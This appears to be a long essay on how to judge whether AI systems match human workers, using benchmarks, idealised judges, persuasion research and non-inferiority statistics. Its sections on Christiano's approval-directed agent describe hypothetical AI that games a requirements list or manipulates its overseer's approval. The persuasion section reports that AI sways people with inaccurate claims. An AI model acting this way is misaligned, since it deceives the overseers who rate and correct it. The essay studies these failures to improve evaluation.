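Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what somebody does with it on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with one student who passes an exam by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. As *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) summarises his argument, a score may not reflect competence, because researchers give tasks to people and machines in different ways.

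The average human score on the original ARC puzzles measures performance in this sense. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured that average, warned that it reflects "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at a given rate of pay. Different pay, time pressure or recruitment might change it, according to the paper. Whether any person can solve a puzzle at all is a question about competence, and the paper suggests that the answer will hold up better over time.

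Models can also have abilities that a test doesn't reveal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer a question in the required format but assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* argues that researchers are quick to suspect that a model has passed a test without having the underlying ability, but much slower to consider that a model with the ability might fail.

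For usefulness, performance matters more than competence, because Christiano's definition counts only what people can efficiently get a program to do. Competence becomes important when conditions are easy to improve. If a program fails because of a setting that anybody can change in a minute, the hospital should change the setting before judging the program. Likewise, if a translator makes mistakes because nobody has given her a list of the ward's abbreviations, the hospital should give her the list before judging her.

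### The same conditions or the usual ones?

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) aims to test people and models that are equally unprepared. It compares the model to a person who walks into a testing centre for the first time, with no training and no advice on strategy. The designers worry that engineers who know the games can put their own solutions into the harness. The Decoder reports that a hand-crafted harness brought Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game that was already known, a score that partly measures the engineers' work. Using the same plain harness for every model also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

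OpenAI objected in July 2026 that a plain harness can severely limit a model's performance. The harness then in use discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and deleted old moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products. The company benefits from higher scores, but its objection is a good one, since ARC Prize's human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next.

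People and machines can receive the same information, as in ARC Prize's tests, and still differ in what they can do with it. The human testers could use their memories but had no scratch pad and couldn't run code. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs in a separate trial, it cautioned that the results reflected both the model and its tools.

Someone who wants to know whether a program can replace Ana should let both work as they normally would. Ana keeps her dictionary and her telephone, and the program runs with the settings the hospital would buy. A harness the vendor's engineers built for the test shouldn't count unless customers get it too. Identical conditions are better for isolating one ability or for comparing models with each other.

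In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*, which takes a similar position on comparing models. It recommends that evaluators always score answers by the same criteria, but decide how strictly to standardise the way models produce those answers based on what they want to find out. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses, with a label on each.

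### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can allow for all these choices only if they know about them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological abilities. When developers compare a model with people, STREAM requires them to report at least:

- how many people took part and what their qualifications were
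- how they scored
- how much time they had and which resources they could use.

For full credit, developers must also explain how they recruited and motivated people, how long a typical question took, and how uncertain the human scores are. They must disclose any important difference between the human test and the machine test. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score.

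McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a good report. In it, fifteen specialists with doctorates have eight hours for a test and may use the internet, but not AI tools. They earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and they average 62%. A reader who learns that a model scored 65% on the same test knows fairly well which people it has matched.

McCaslin and colleagues also warn that a poorly motivated panel will set the baseline too low and may lead readers to overstate a model's danger. In a company's advertising, the same panel would make the model look more useful than it is. But STREAM assesses only how a baseline is reported, so a developer could earn full credit by honestly describing a bad one.

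Developers were not meeting the STREAM standard when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three companies included several of the recommended details about their tests, but many details were included inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers human comparisons more briefly. It advises evaluators who compare AI with alternatives such as human workers to use validated, statistically robust baselines, which help readers tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor.

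### People who already work with AI

The specialists in STREAM's example could not use AI, but fewer and fewer people work without it. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey in which 21% of US workers said in late 2025 that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16% a year earlier, and Ana may well do the same.

Suppose that Ana gets 90 of every 100 sheets right by herself and 96 when she starts from the program's drafts. The program alone gets 93 right, so the claim that it "beats professional translators" is true of Ana only when she works without it. The substitution definition compares projects, and the hospital's current project uses Ana with the program. If the hospital dismissed her, it would get three fewer correct sheets in every 100.

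This standard changes, because a better program may also make Ana better. The program matches her only once she adds nothing to its work. That is the right test for a hospital deciding whether it still needs her, but a poor way to track the program's progress over the years. McCaslin and colleagues describe a similar problem with judging each new model only against other models. As the comparison models improve, readers can lose sight of how capable all of them have become. To track progress, researchers need to compare the program with people who work without AI, or at least with the same tools every year.

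AI doesn't always raise the human standard. Margondai and colleagues describe experiments, most of them older than today's language models, in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. If Ana kept changing drafts that were already right, she might get only 91 sheets right with the program's help, and the program alone would beat her whether or not she used it.

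The skill of unaided people may also change. In one study, experienced doctors began to use AI routinely to find a certain kind of growth during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time before the change and 22.4% afterwards. Critics replied that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study covered only nineteen doctors, so it is far from certain that the doctors lost any skill. But if they did, testing them without AI would set a lower standard than before, which a machine could meet without having improved.

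## How does an idealised judge's verdict differ from a benchmark score?

Christiano gave three alternative instructions for a machine that runs a conference: follow a list of requirements, copy successful organisers, or maximise satisfaction. Each resembles a way of scoring work, and each goes wrong at a different point.

Suppose the owners ask for at least 300 attendees, 40 talks, 90% of talks starting on time, and a total cost below $200,000. A machine working only from this list could meet every requirement by hiring a cheap hall far from any airport, filling the seats with free tickets and inviting speakers who have given the same talk for years. The owners didn't write that people should hear something new, because a human organiser wouldn't need to be told. They can add that requirement, but then they must specify how new a talk has to be and who decides, and the list will still omit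 other things they care about, which the machine could neglect in the same way.

A machine can imitate past organisers without a list, but their choices don't reveal their reasons. If the best conference of the decade took place in Lisbon, in May, with a two-hour lunch, those facts don't show whether the city, the month or the lunch made it good. The machine may copy the city but shorten the lunch, even though people met their next co-authors there.

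If the machine maximises satisfaction instead, the problem is how to measure it. Attendees who fill in a form on their way out know whether they enjoyed the food, but not whether a conversation will lead to a paper. The owners could wait a year and interview every attendee for an hour, but that would take 300 hours and still capture only what people remembered.

A benchmark can have all of these faults, because somebody fixes the tasks in advance, often stores human answers for comparison, and chooses a scoring rule that is easy to apply. An idealised judge is still a person who is asked whether the work is good, but unlike the tired attendee, this person has as much time and information as the question needs.

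### Choosing actions by predicted approval

In 2014 Christiano also proposed building a machine around such a judge. Hugh, the worker in the steering problem, now oversees a machine called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this an approval-directed agent. Arthur might compare twenty venues for the conference by predicting what Hugh would think of each after a long look, without asking him about any of them.

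In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano defines V(a) as the extent to which the operator, Hugh, would consider an action a to be good "upon reflection". The agent, Arthur, chooses the action with the highest V(a). Since Arthur can only estimate V, it matters how Hugh uses the scale. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that has, by Arthur's estimate, a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur expects Hugh to know whether it will collapse. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01. Arthur therefore crosses, although few people would risk their lives at those odds to save a few minutes.

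Hugh can prevent this with graded ratings. If he gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. A test that marks every answer either right or wrong has the same defect as Hugh's cruder scale, because a fatal dose on a discharge sheet loses no more marks than a misspelt street name.

Hugh needs less idealising because he rates actions rather than whole futures. Christiano argues that to rate a whole future, Hugh might have to learn more than humanity yet knows and decide what kind of society he wants. To rate an action well enough to guide Arthur, he needs to know only what Arthur knows. Suppose one of two boxes contains a diamond, and Hugh could work out which if he reflected for long enough. If Arthur has to choose today and today's evidence favours box A, Hugh can approve of box A with only that evidence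 and as much thinking time as Arthur has. Likewise, he can judge whether a machine booked a sensible venue in March without knowing whether it rained in June.

Hugh's approval also covers things nobody thought to mention. Suppose Arthur could predict its user better by dissecting the user's brain. Christiano points out that the user obviously wouldn't approve. Someone who instead told the machine to learn as much as possible about its user would have to write an exception for this and for every other horrible way of learning about people.

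Christiano expected Hugh's mistakes to do limited damage as well. If Hugh was apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would work half-heartedly, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it with all its ability. This seems right if careless ratings are merely vague, but if a careless Hugh reliably prefers plans that sound confident, Arthur will supply them.

### What idealisation adds

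Suppose a nurse who reads Spanish has two minutes to decide whether a translated discharge sheet is good. Idealising her could mean giving her:

- more time, so that she can compare every dose with the English
- more information, such as the patient's notes, which show whether "MS" on the English sheet meant morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate
- assistance from a pharmacist and a professional translator
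- resistance to manipulation, so that a handsome layout or a confident covering note doesn't affect her verdict.

Arbital's follow-up post on the steering problem counts the judge's two-minute verdict as a mistake if she would change it after thinking about it enough and having it explained to her. Christiano calls this a black-box method because it relies on what people would say and ignores why they would say it. A white-box method would examine how she reached her verdict and look for places where her reasoning departed from the facts. Christiano found this more promising at first sight, but he didn't know what kind of algorithm could pick out a person's errors, even with a perfect model of that person and unlimited time. The drawback of the black-box method is that a machine might have good evidence that the judge is making a mistake and still act on her verdict, because its only goal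 is to follow that verdict.

More thinking can also change the judge. Christiano worried that the answer to "What would I say if I thought for a very long time?" might surprise him. He might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He was more comfortable asking what he would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions.

Training a machine on the judge's answers limits the reflection further, because somebody has to actually do it. Arbital suggests that people interact with existing AI systems for perhaps a week, and leaves open whether they would then be informed enough to judge a machine's decisions.

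An idealised judge and a benchmark are strong in nearly opposite places:

| | Benchmark score | Idealised judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fixed before the test | Open: any piece of work, even a single conference |
| Side effects | Count only if the scoring rule covers them | Count if the judge knows and cares about them |
| Unstated aims | Earn nothing | Count as far as the judge understands them |
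| Repeatability | High, since the same answers get the same marks | Doubtful, since people may idealise the judge differently |
| Cost | Mostly in building the test; further answers are cheap | Nobody can pay it in full, and even an approximation takes skilled time for each new piece of work |
| Ways to be fooled | Answers memorised in advance, tricks that satisfy the rule, errors in the answer key | Persuasive descriptions, work too hard to follow, harm that stays hidden |

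An idealised judge's greatest disadvantage is that he doesn't exist, so nobody can observe his verdict the way they can observe a benchmark score. The verdict is a claim about what somebody would say in circumstances that never arise. Two people who mark a test with the same key will get the same score, even if the key is wrong. But they may never agree on what Hugh would say after a year's thought, because they can't ask him.

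People can still estimate how often quick verdicts differ from more careful ones. Suppose nurses have spent two minutes judging each of 200 translated sheets. The hospital picks 30 at random and has a pharmacist and a translator spend an hour on each, using the patient's notes. If six of the 30 verdicts change, the quick verdicts are probably wrong about a fifth of the time, although with so few sheets the true share could be from about 8% to 39%.

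The hospital should also check whether the changed verdicts were mostly on the program's sheets or on Ana's. If five of the six were on program sheets that the nurses had wrongly passed, the quick reading probably made the program look too good compared with Ana. If the errors were spread evenly between the two, the comparison may be sound even though many individual verdicts were wrong. An hour with a pharmacist is still far from an ideal judgment, and some mistakes will remain.

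### Work the judge cannot follow

Christiano's approval-directed agent, Arthur, acts only on what looks good to both itself and Hugh, the human who rates its actions. Its choices can therefore never be better than the less able of the two could make. Christiano gives the example of chess, where Arthur should make good moves but will make moves that Hugh thinks are good. Suppose Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that wins twelve moves later. Hugh studies it for an hour, sees only a lost queen, and would rate the move badly. Arthur can predict this, so it plays a weaker move. Hugh would judge better with more time, or with someone to explain the winning line. But if the proof has more branches than he can keep in mind, he must either trust Arthur or reject the move.

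For chess, a simple score works better than Hugh because the game has exact rules for who has won. If Arthur aims to win games, it can play moves that no person understands, and people can still verify the results. A conference has no such rules, which is why people would want a judge for it. But Arthur might have a brilliant way to arrange the poster sessions that Hugh would dismiss as chaos, however long he thought about it. Arthur would then arrange them in the ordinary way, and nobody would find out that a better arrangement was possible.

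Hugh's reported approval can also differ from his real approval. Suppose engineers could simulate Hugh, show him a description of every possible action, and have Arthur take whichever one made Hugh turn an approval dial the furthest. Among so many descriptions, the winner might well be one that confused or brainwashed him. Arbital acknowledges that when a machine optimises its actions for approval, merely looking at them may distort a person's judgment. Some safety researchers think this problem defeats the idea. Christiano partly defends it by arguing that manipulation helps the machine only when it shows an action to a person, not when it carries the action out. The winning action might therefore be harmless, but its high rating would not be evidence that it was good.

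He also suggested applying approval to the machine's internal steps. Before it settles on an action, Arthur takes many small steps, such as deciding what to calculate and which plans to look for. If Arthur chose each step because Hugh would approve of it, Arthur would not search for descriptions that trick Hugh, since Hugh would disapprove of the search. This partly solves the problem but also moves it to the small steps, because Hugh can misjudge those too, and there are many more of them than there are final actions.

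### How easily real judges are swayed

In practice, a real person has to stand in for the idealised judge, so it matters how well people resist a persuasive machine. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages about it with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

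The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had voted on which issues to argue, had done about eight hours of paid research, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, they still moved people 4.1 points less than the AI did. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

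Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The accuracy of the claims mattered little. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants seldom noticed when a partner was unreliable. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with participants' impression that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants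 feeling that they had learned a lot.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These people were forming opinions about policies and charities, not grading work. They were also strangers to their partners and had volunteered for online surveys. A pharmacist with a sheet and a list of doses should be much harder to mislead. But an evaluator who lets a program explain its own work puts the judge in something like the participants' position, because the program can produce fluent claims faster than anyone can check them. Assistance is therefore the riskiest part of idealisation if the helper is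 the machine being judged, or a similar one. Evaluators can limit the length of the explanations, have somebody else check the claims, or let the judge read the work without an explanation. The human-speed result suggests that a length limit would help, although it wouldn't stop a short falsehood.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's average effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become undetectable. So a person's verdict straight after a persuasive conversation can be a poor guide to what they will say later. The later verdict isn't necessarily wiser, though, because people may have forgotten good arguments as well as bad ones.

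### A judge made of many copies

One way to get a stronger judge without trusting the machine is to combine many ordinary judgments. In 2016 Christiano described a procedure he called capability amplification, in which a person answers a question by putting easier questions to many copies of a weaker question-answerer. In his example, the weak system can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. But it can answer how chemists measure solubility and how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water, which is 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person combines these answers and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

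The helpers can also be copies of a person. Suppose Hugh has one day to judge the conference and can pass questions to copies of himself, each of whom also has one day and can consult further copies. In the thought experiment, the answers come back almost at once. If every copy consults ten others and the questions go down three levels, the judge consists of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies, who together do about three years' work. One can go through the accounts, another can read the papers that came out of the conference, and a hundred can each interview three attendees. Because no copy has to think for longer than a day, nobody has to guess how three years alone with the problem would change Hugh.

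Christiano noted that this method is hard to apply when a task takes more than a day to learn. Suppose the copies have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and Hugh has never encountered calculus. No copy can learn calculus and then relativity in one day. They can leave notes for each other, but once the notes take more than a day to read and understand, a new copy is no better off than the last. The understanding would have to be spread over a great many copies, none of whom grasped the theory. Christiano thought it sounded hard for them to cooperate in writing individual sentences that explained it correctly.

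Judging someone else's textbook is not much easier. One copy could check a line of algebra and another a date, but whether a chapter gives readers the right picture of curved space depends on the whole chapter, and no copy would understand it well enough to judge. Christiano suspected that evaluating experts' arguments involves most of the same difficulties as doing the work from scratch. An ordinary test might work better here than the elaborate judge. Fifty students could study one textbook and fifty others a rival, to see which group solves more problems. The test would miss much of what makes a textbook good, but the people running it would need only a reliable answer key, not an understanding of relativity.

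### Why an idealised verdict should count at all

Some philosophers use idealised judges to define what is good for a person, a much larger task than grading textbooks. Norlin (1995) summarises their view, known as a full information account, on which a person's good is roughly whatever she would choose for herself if she fully understood, both intellectually and imaginatively, her circumstances and the lives open to her. This better-informed self is her "Ideal Advisor". The objections to this view concern whole lives, but several also apply to a judge of conferences.

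Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. The essayist Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the argument as a choice between bad options. An advisor who hasn't lived a life may lack knowledge that only living it provides. One who lives every possible life in turn carries knowledge from earlier lives into later ones, and so doesn't experience them as the person would. One who forgets each life before starting the next avoids this problem but produces separate verdicts, which may conflict. A judge of conferences faces a small version of the same choice. After attending fifty, she can't experience another as a nervous newcomer does, and if she asks a newcomer, she has two verdicts to reconcile.

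The usual reply is that Sobel asks for too much. Gwern points out that the argument fails unless the advisor never errs. Gwern also reports two academic replies from 2006. Stephen Campbell argued that an advisor could compare lives two at a time and reach a ranking that was accurate without being perfectly precise, much as people rank flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa argued that an advisor could assess a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. These replies work well for conferences, where, for example, a judge who has never been a shy newcomer can still learn that half the newcomers left before lunch.

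Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), also objects that people value things as they do partly because of the limits that idealisation removes. Attendees value a short programme because they have two days and get tired, but a judge with endless time and patience might see no point in brevity. This doesn't rule out idealised judges, but they have to take the attendees' limits into account without sharing them.

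Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with people who must choose between very different lives, such as a religious or a secular life, or a career in the arts or in business. Each choice would turn them into a different person with different loves and hates. She questions why the wishes of a fully informed self should have any authority over the actual person. One of her reasons is that full information accounts identify people with their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals can count among a person's motives, so the fully informed self can take them into account.

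A comment under Gwern's post quotes an argument from the philosopher David Enoch that bears on why anyone would idealise a judge. People keep their watches charged because the time doesn't depend on what a watch shows, and a charged watch is more likely to be right. If a watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and nobody would need to charge it. Similarly, the dose on a discharge sheet is right or wrong whatever a judge thinks, so there is an obvious reason to want a well-informed judge. If the judge's verdict is what makes a conference good, that reason disappears, and someone has to explain why a well-informed verdict should count for more than a hasty one.

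Most of what matters about a conference is more like the dose than this suggests. Whether people learned anything, met collaborators or felt unwelcome are matters of fact, and a careful judge is more likely to get them right. Weighing them against each other is harder. Suppose one version of the judge spends a year reading the papers from the conference, and another spends it listening to people who felt ignored there. Even if each then studies the other's evidence, the order in which they saw it may affect their judgement, and they may rank Hugh's conference and the machine's differently.

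People who disagree about a machine's usefulness can't settle the matter by asking which of them an ideal judge would side with if they also disagree about what an ideal judge is like. It also isn't enough for a judge to endorse the process that formed her views, because a thoroughly brainwashed judge would endorse the brainwashing. Adding another judge to check the process only raises the question of who checks that judge.

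Nobody has shown that the different versions would agree, though they might. Another commenter on Gwern's post defends a more modest position with the example of baldness. A good definition of "bald" shouldn't draw a sharp line between two heads with almost the same amount of hair, and a good account of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives. If well-informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, it may be reasonable to conclude that neither is better. On this view, the machine's conference is better than Hugh's if every reasonable way of idealising the judge favours it. If different idealisations lead to different verdicts, there may be no fact about which conference is better.

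## What evidence shows that a machine matches people on one task?

Suppose Ana's hospital counts a translated discharge sheet as a success only if a careful reviewer would change nothing in it. Ana translates 200 sheets and succeeds on 80%. A program translates 200 other sheets from the same wards and succeeds on 77%. A statistician finds no significant difference, and the vendor announces that its program is as good as a professional.

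The test result doesn't support the announcement. In an ordinary significance test, the statistician assumes that Ana and the program are equally good and checks whether results like these would then be surprising. They wouldn't be, but 200 sheets are so few that the results would also be unsurprising if the program were considerably worse. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that a non-significant result is compatible with both equal performance and too little data. If such a result counted as proof of equal performance, the vendor could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer sheets.

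A confidence interval makes the uncertainty visible. The measured difference is −3 points, and its standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200 + 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated difference, from about −11 to +5 points. So the program could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points worse than Ana to 5 points better.

This kind of uncertainty has made some tests of medical software easier to pass. In one test of programs that detect seizures in newborn babies, researchers put the program in the place of each human expert in turn and measured how much the panel's agreement changed. The program passed if the 95% interval for the change included zero for at least one expert, so a small, noisy study was more likely to produce a pass. In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole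 and colleagues (2025) instead required any loss of agreement to stay within a margin. They tested a 2019 detector that an earlier study had reported as non-inferior under a different criterion. It failed because the cautious estimate of the change in agreement was −0.176, beyond the permitted −0.077.

### The non-inferiority test

Drug researchers often face the vendor's problem, because it would be wrong to give seriously ill patients a placebo when a working treatment exists. Instead, they try to show that the new drug isn't much worse than the old one. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, describes the method, which evaluators can also use to compare machines with people.

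Before the test, the evaluators fix a margin M, the largest shortfall that they will still accept as "as good as". They then assume that the machine falls short by M or more and look for evidence against that assumption:

- starting assumption: human − machine ≥ M
- claim to establish: human − machine < M.

The vendor can claim that the machine matches people if the whole 95% interval for the machine's score minus the human's lies above −M, where M is the largest shortfall that still counts as a match. With too little data, the interval is too wide for the machine to pass, which gives the vendor a reason to test more sheets.

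With a margin of 5 points, the same 3-point difference leads to opposite verdicts depending on how many sheets each worker translates:

| Sheets each | 95% interval | Significantly worse than Ana? | Non-inferior to Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −11 to +5 | No | No |
| 4,000 | −4.8 to −1.2 | Yes | Yes |

The two answers in the second row are compatible. After 4,000 sheets each, the hospital can be confident that the program is worse than Ana and that the difference is less than 5 points. The FDA illustrates the same outcome with an invented drug trial. The vendor could truthfully advertise this program as "non-inferior" while a competitor truthfully called it "significantly worse", so a buyer should ask for the interval and the margin.

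Equivalence is stricter than non-inferiority because the interval must lie between −M and +M. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers both. Non-inferiority is the right test for replacing Ana, since a hospital has no reason to reject a program for being better than her. Equivalence suits cases where a difference in either direction does harm, as with a program meant to answer a survey the way the public would.

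Narrower margins require many more sheets. If Ana and the program both truly succeeded on 80% of sheets, the hospital would need about 1,000 sheets from each for an 80% chance of passing the test with a 5-point margin. With a 1-point margin, it would need about 25,000 from each, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

Giving both workers the same sheets usually narrows the interval, because sheets that are easy or hard for everyone no longer add noise. Suppose that out of 200 shared sheets, Ana alone succeeds on 20, the program alone succeeds on 14, and both succeed or both fail on the rest. The difference is still 3 points, but the interval shrinks to about −9 to +3.

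The sheets also have to be independent. If the vendor runs its program 20 times on the same 200 sheets, it gets 4,000 translations but has still tested the program on only 200 sheets. Krishnamachari calls this pseudoreplication and notes that it can make an interval absurdly narrow. Similarly, testing Ana on 4,000 sheets shows a lot about Ana but little about translators in general, because she is only one translator.

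### Who should set the margin?

If the hospital issues 10,000 sheets a year, a five-point margin allows 500 more faulty ones, a quarter more than Ana's failure rate of 20% would produce. For a translator who failed on 2% of sheets, the same margin would allow more than three times as many failures.

The FDA distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole benefit of the old drug over a placebo, which researchers estimate from past trials. A new drug that meets only this margin has some effect, but it may not be nearly as effective as the old one. M2 is smaller, and doctors choose it by judging how much of the old drug's benefit patients must keep. A translation program that met only a margin like M1 would be better than no translation, but a claim that it can replace Ana needs a margin like M2.

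Drug companies disliked having to make that judgment. EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, commented on the FDA's 2010 draft that M2 required a "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood decision". Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version offered no new definition. The statisticians were right that no formula produces M2, because the number of faulty sheets a hospital should tolerate depends on what happens to the patients who receive them, which statistics alone can't settle.

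Evaluators have justified margins in several ways. Krishnamachari recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service agreement or the known noise in the measurements, rather than on a round number. Kljajic and colleagues resample the data and base their margin on how much the agreement among experts varies. This avoids requiring a program to be more consistent than the experts, but it also makes the margin more generous when the expert data are noisier.

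Others allow a larger shortfall because machines are cheap. Christiano's substitution definition allows some extra cost but no extra failures, so a margin on success is a further concession, and whoever sets it should be answerable to the people who bear the failures. If the hospital's finance office sets the margin, the hospital keeps the savings while patients receive the additional faulty sheets. Clinicians and patients' representatives would be better placed to choose it. They should do so before anyone sees the results, because someone who knows that the interval ends at −4.8 can too easily justify a margin of 5 points.

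### Careless tests make workers look alike

Sloppy work usually makes it harder for a trial to show that one drug is better than another, but it can make it easier for a non-inferiority trial to succeed. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial that is poor at detecting differences makes treatments look more similar than they are.

Suppose Ana succeeds on 80% of sheets and the program on only 60%, but an overworked reviewer judges four out of five sheets by tossing a coin. Ana's expected score falls to 56% and the program's to 52%. The real gap of 20 points now looks like 4, so with enough sheets, the program will pass a test that allows it to trail Ana by up to 5 points.

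Drug researchers can guard against this by including a placebo group, where it is ethical, because a trial that doesn't show a difference between the old drug and a placebo provides little evidence about the new one. The hospital can similarly slip in sheets from a program it already knows is bad. If the reviewers don't mark those sheets clearly lower than Ana's, the hospital should discard the comparison.

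Kljajic and colleagues similarly checked tests of expert equivalence on simulated panels that mixed experts with inaccurate raters. They scored each test from 0 to 1 on how well it distinguished the two groups. A rule requiring a candidate to match just one panel member scored about 0.66, the same as passing everyone. A non-inferiority rule based on the panel's average agreement scored at least 0.96.

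### The alternative annotator test

For many tasks there is no answer key, and the best available standard is what several people say. This is common when people work as annotators, who label examples by marking, say, whether a restaurant review is favourable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to decide whether a language model can do this work instead. It has six steps:

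1. At least three people and the model label the same examples. Between 50 and 100 examples are usually enough.
2. The researchers leave one person out. For each example, they compare the model's label with the remaining people's labels, and do the same with the label of the person they left out.
3. They count how often the model agrees with the others at least as well as that person does, and how often that person agrees with them at least as well as the model does. Ties count for both.
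4. They subtract a cost allowance, ε, from the person's figure, because human labels cost more. They then test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the reduced one.
5. They repeat this for every person and correct for having run several tests, since each gives the model another chance to win by luck.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half the people.

Suppose three nurses and a program each decide whether 100 translated sheets are safe to send. Researchers compare the program's and the first nurse's decisions with those of the other two nurses. The program agrees better with them on 10 sheets, the first nurse agrees better on 18, and the two tie on 72. Counting ties for both, the program does at least as well as the nurse on 82% of sheets, and she does at least as well as the program on 90%. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts,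 which lowers her figure to 70%. The program's 12-point lead is then significant before the correction (p ≈ 0.01). With the allowance of 0.1 they suggest for crowd-workers, her figure is 80%, and the program's 2-point lead could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.35).

The cost allowance is a non-inferiority margin. Calderon and colleagues make it largest for experts, because experts are expensive and their labels are more reliable. But experts often do the work where mistakes are most serious, so a hospital might want the smallest allowance there. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, and they list the seriousness of mistakes as one possible reason.

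They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of them, and better prompting raised this to nine datasets. When the allowance was above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and when it was below 0.05, nearly every model failed.

A single verdict could also hide differences within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested could replace a human annotator for judging colour, but they struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion had an irregular border.

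Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, extended the method to data in which different people label different examples. They draw three human labels for each example, replace one with the model's, and measure the change in agreement among the three. They repeat this on many random resamples of the data. The model passes if they can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

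The agreement score is 1 when labels always match and 0 when they match only as often as they would by chance. For restaurant reviews, people's agreement was 0.72, so a model could lower it to about 0.69 and still pass. Every model raised it to at least 0.77. On a dataset about loneliness, people's agreement was 0.90, so a model could lower it only to 0.89. With the best model, agreement fell to 0.61, so none passed.

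Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but even the best can't yet replace an annotator in every kind of labelling.

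### When the majority is wrong

Both annotator tests measure agreement with other people rather than correctness. Suppose a translated sheet says "mg" where the English says "mcg", a thousandfold overdose. All three nurses miss the error, but the program correctly marks the sheet as unsafe. Whichever nurse the researchers leave out, she agrees with the other two and the program doesn't, so the program loses all three comparisons.

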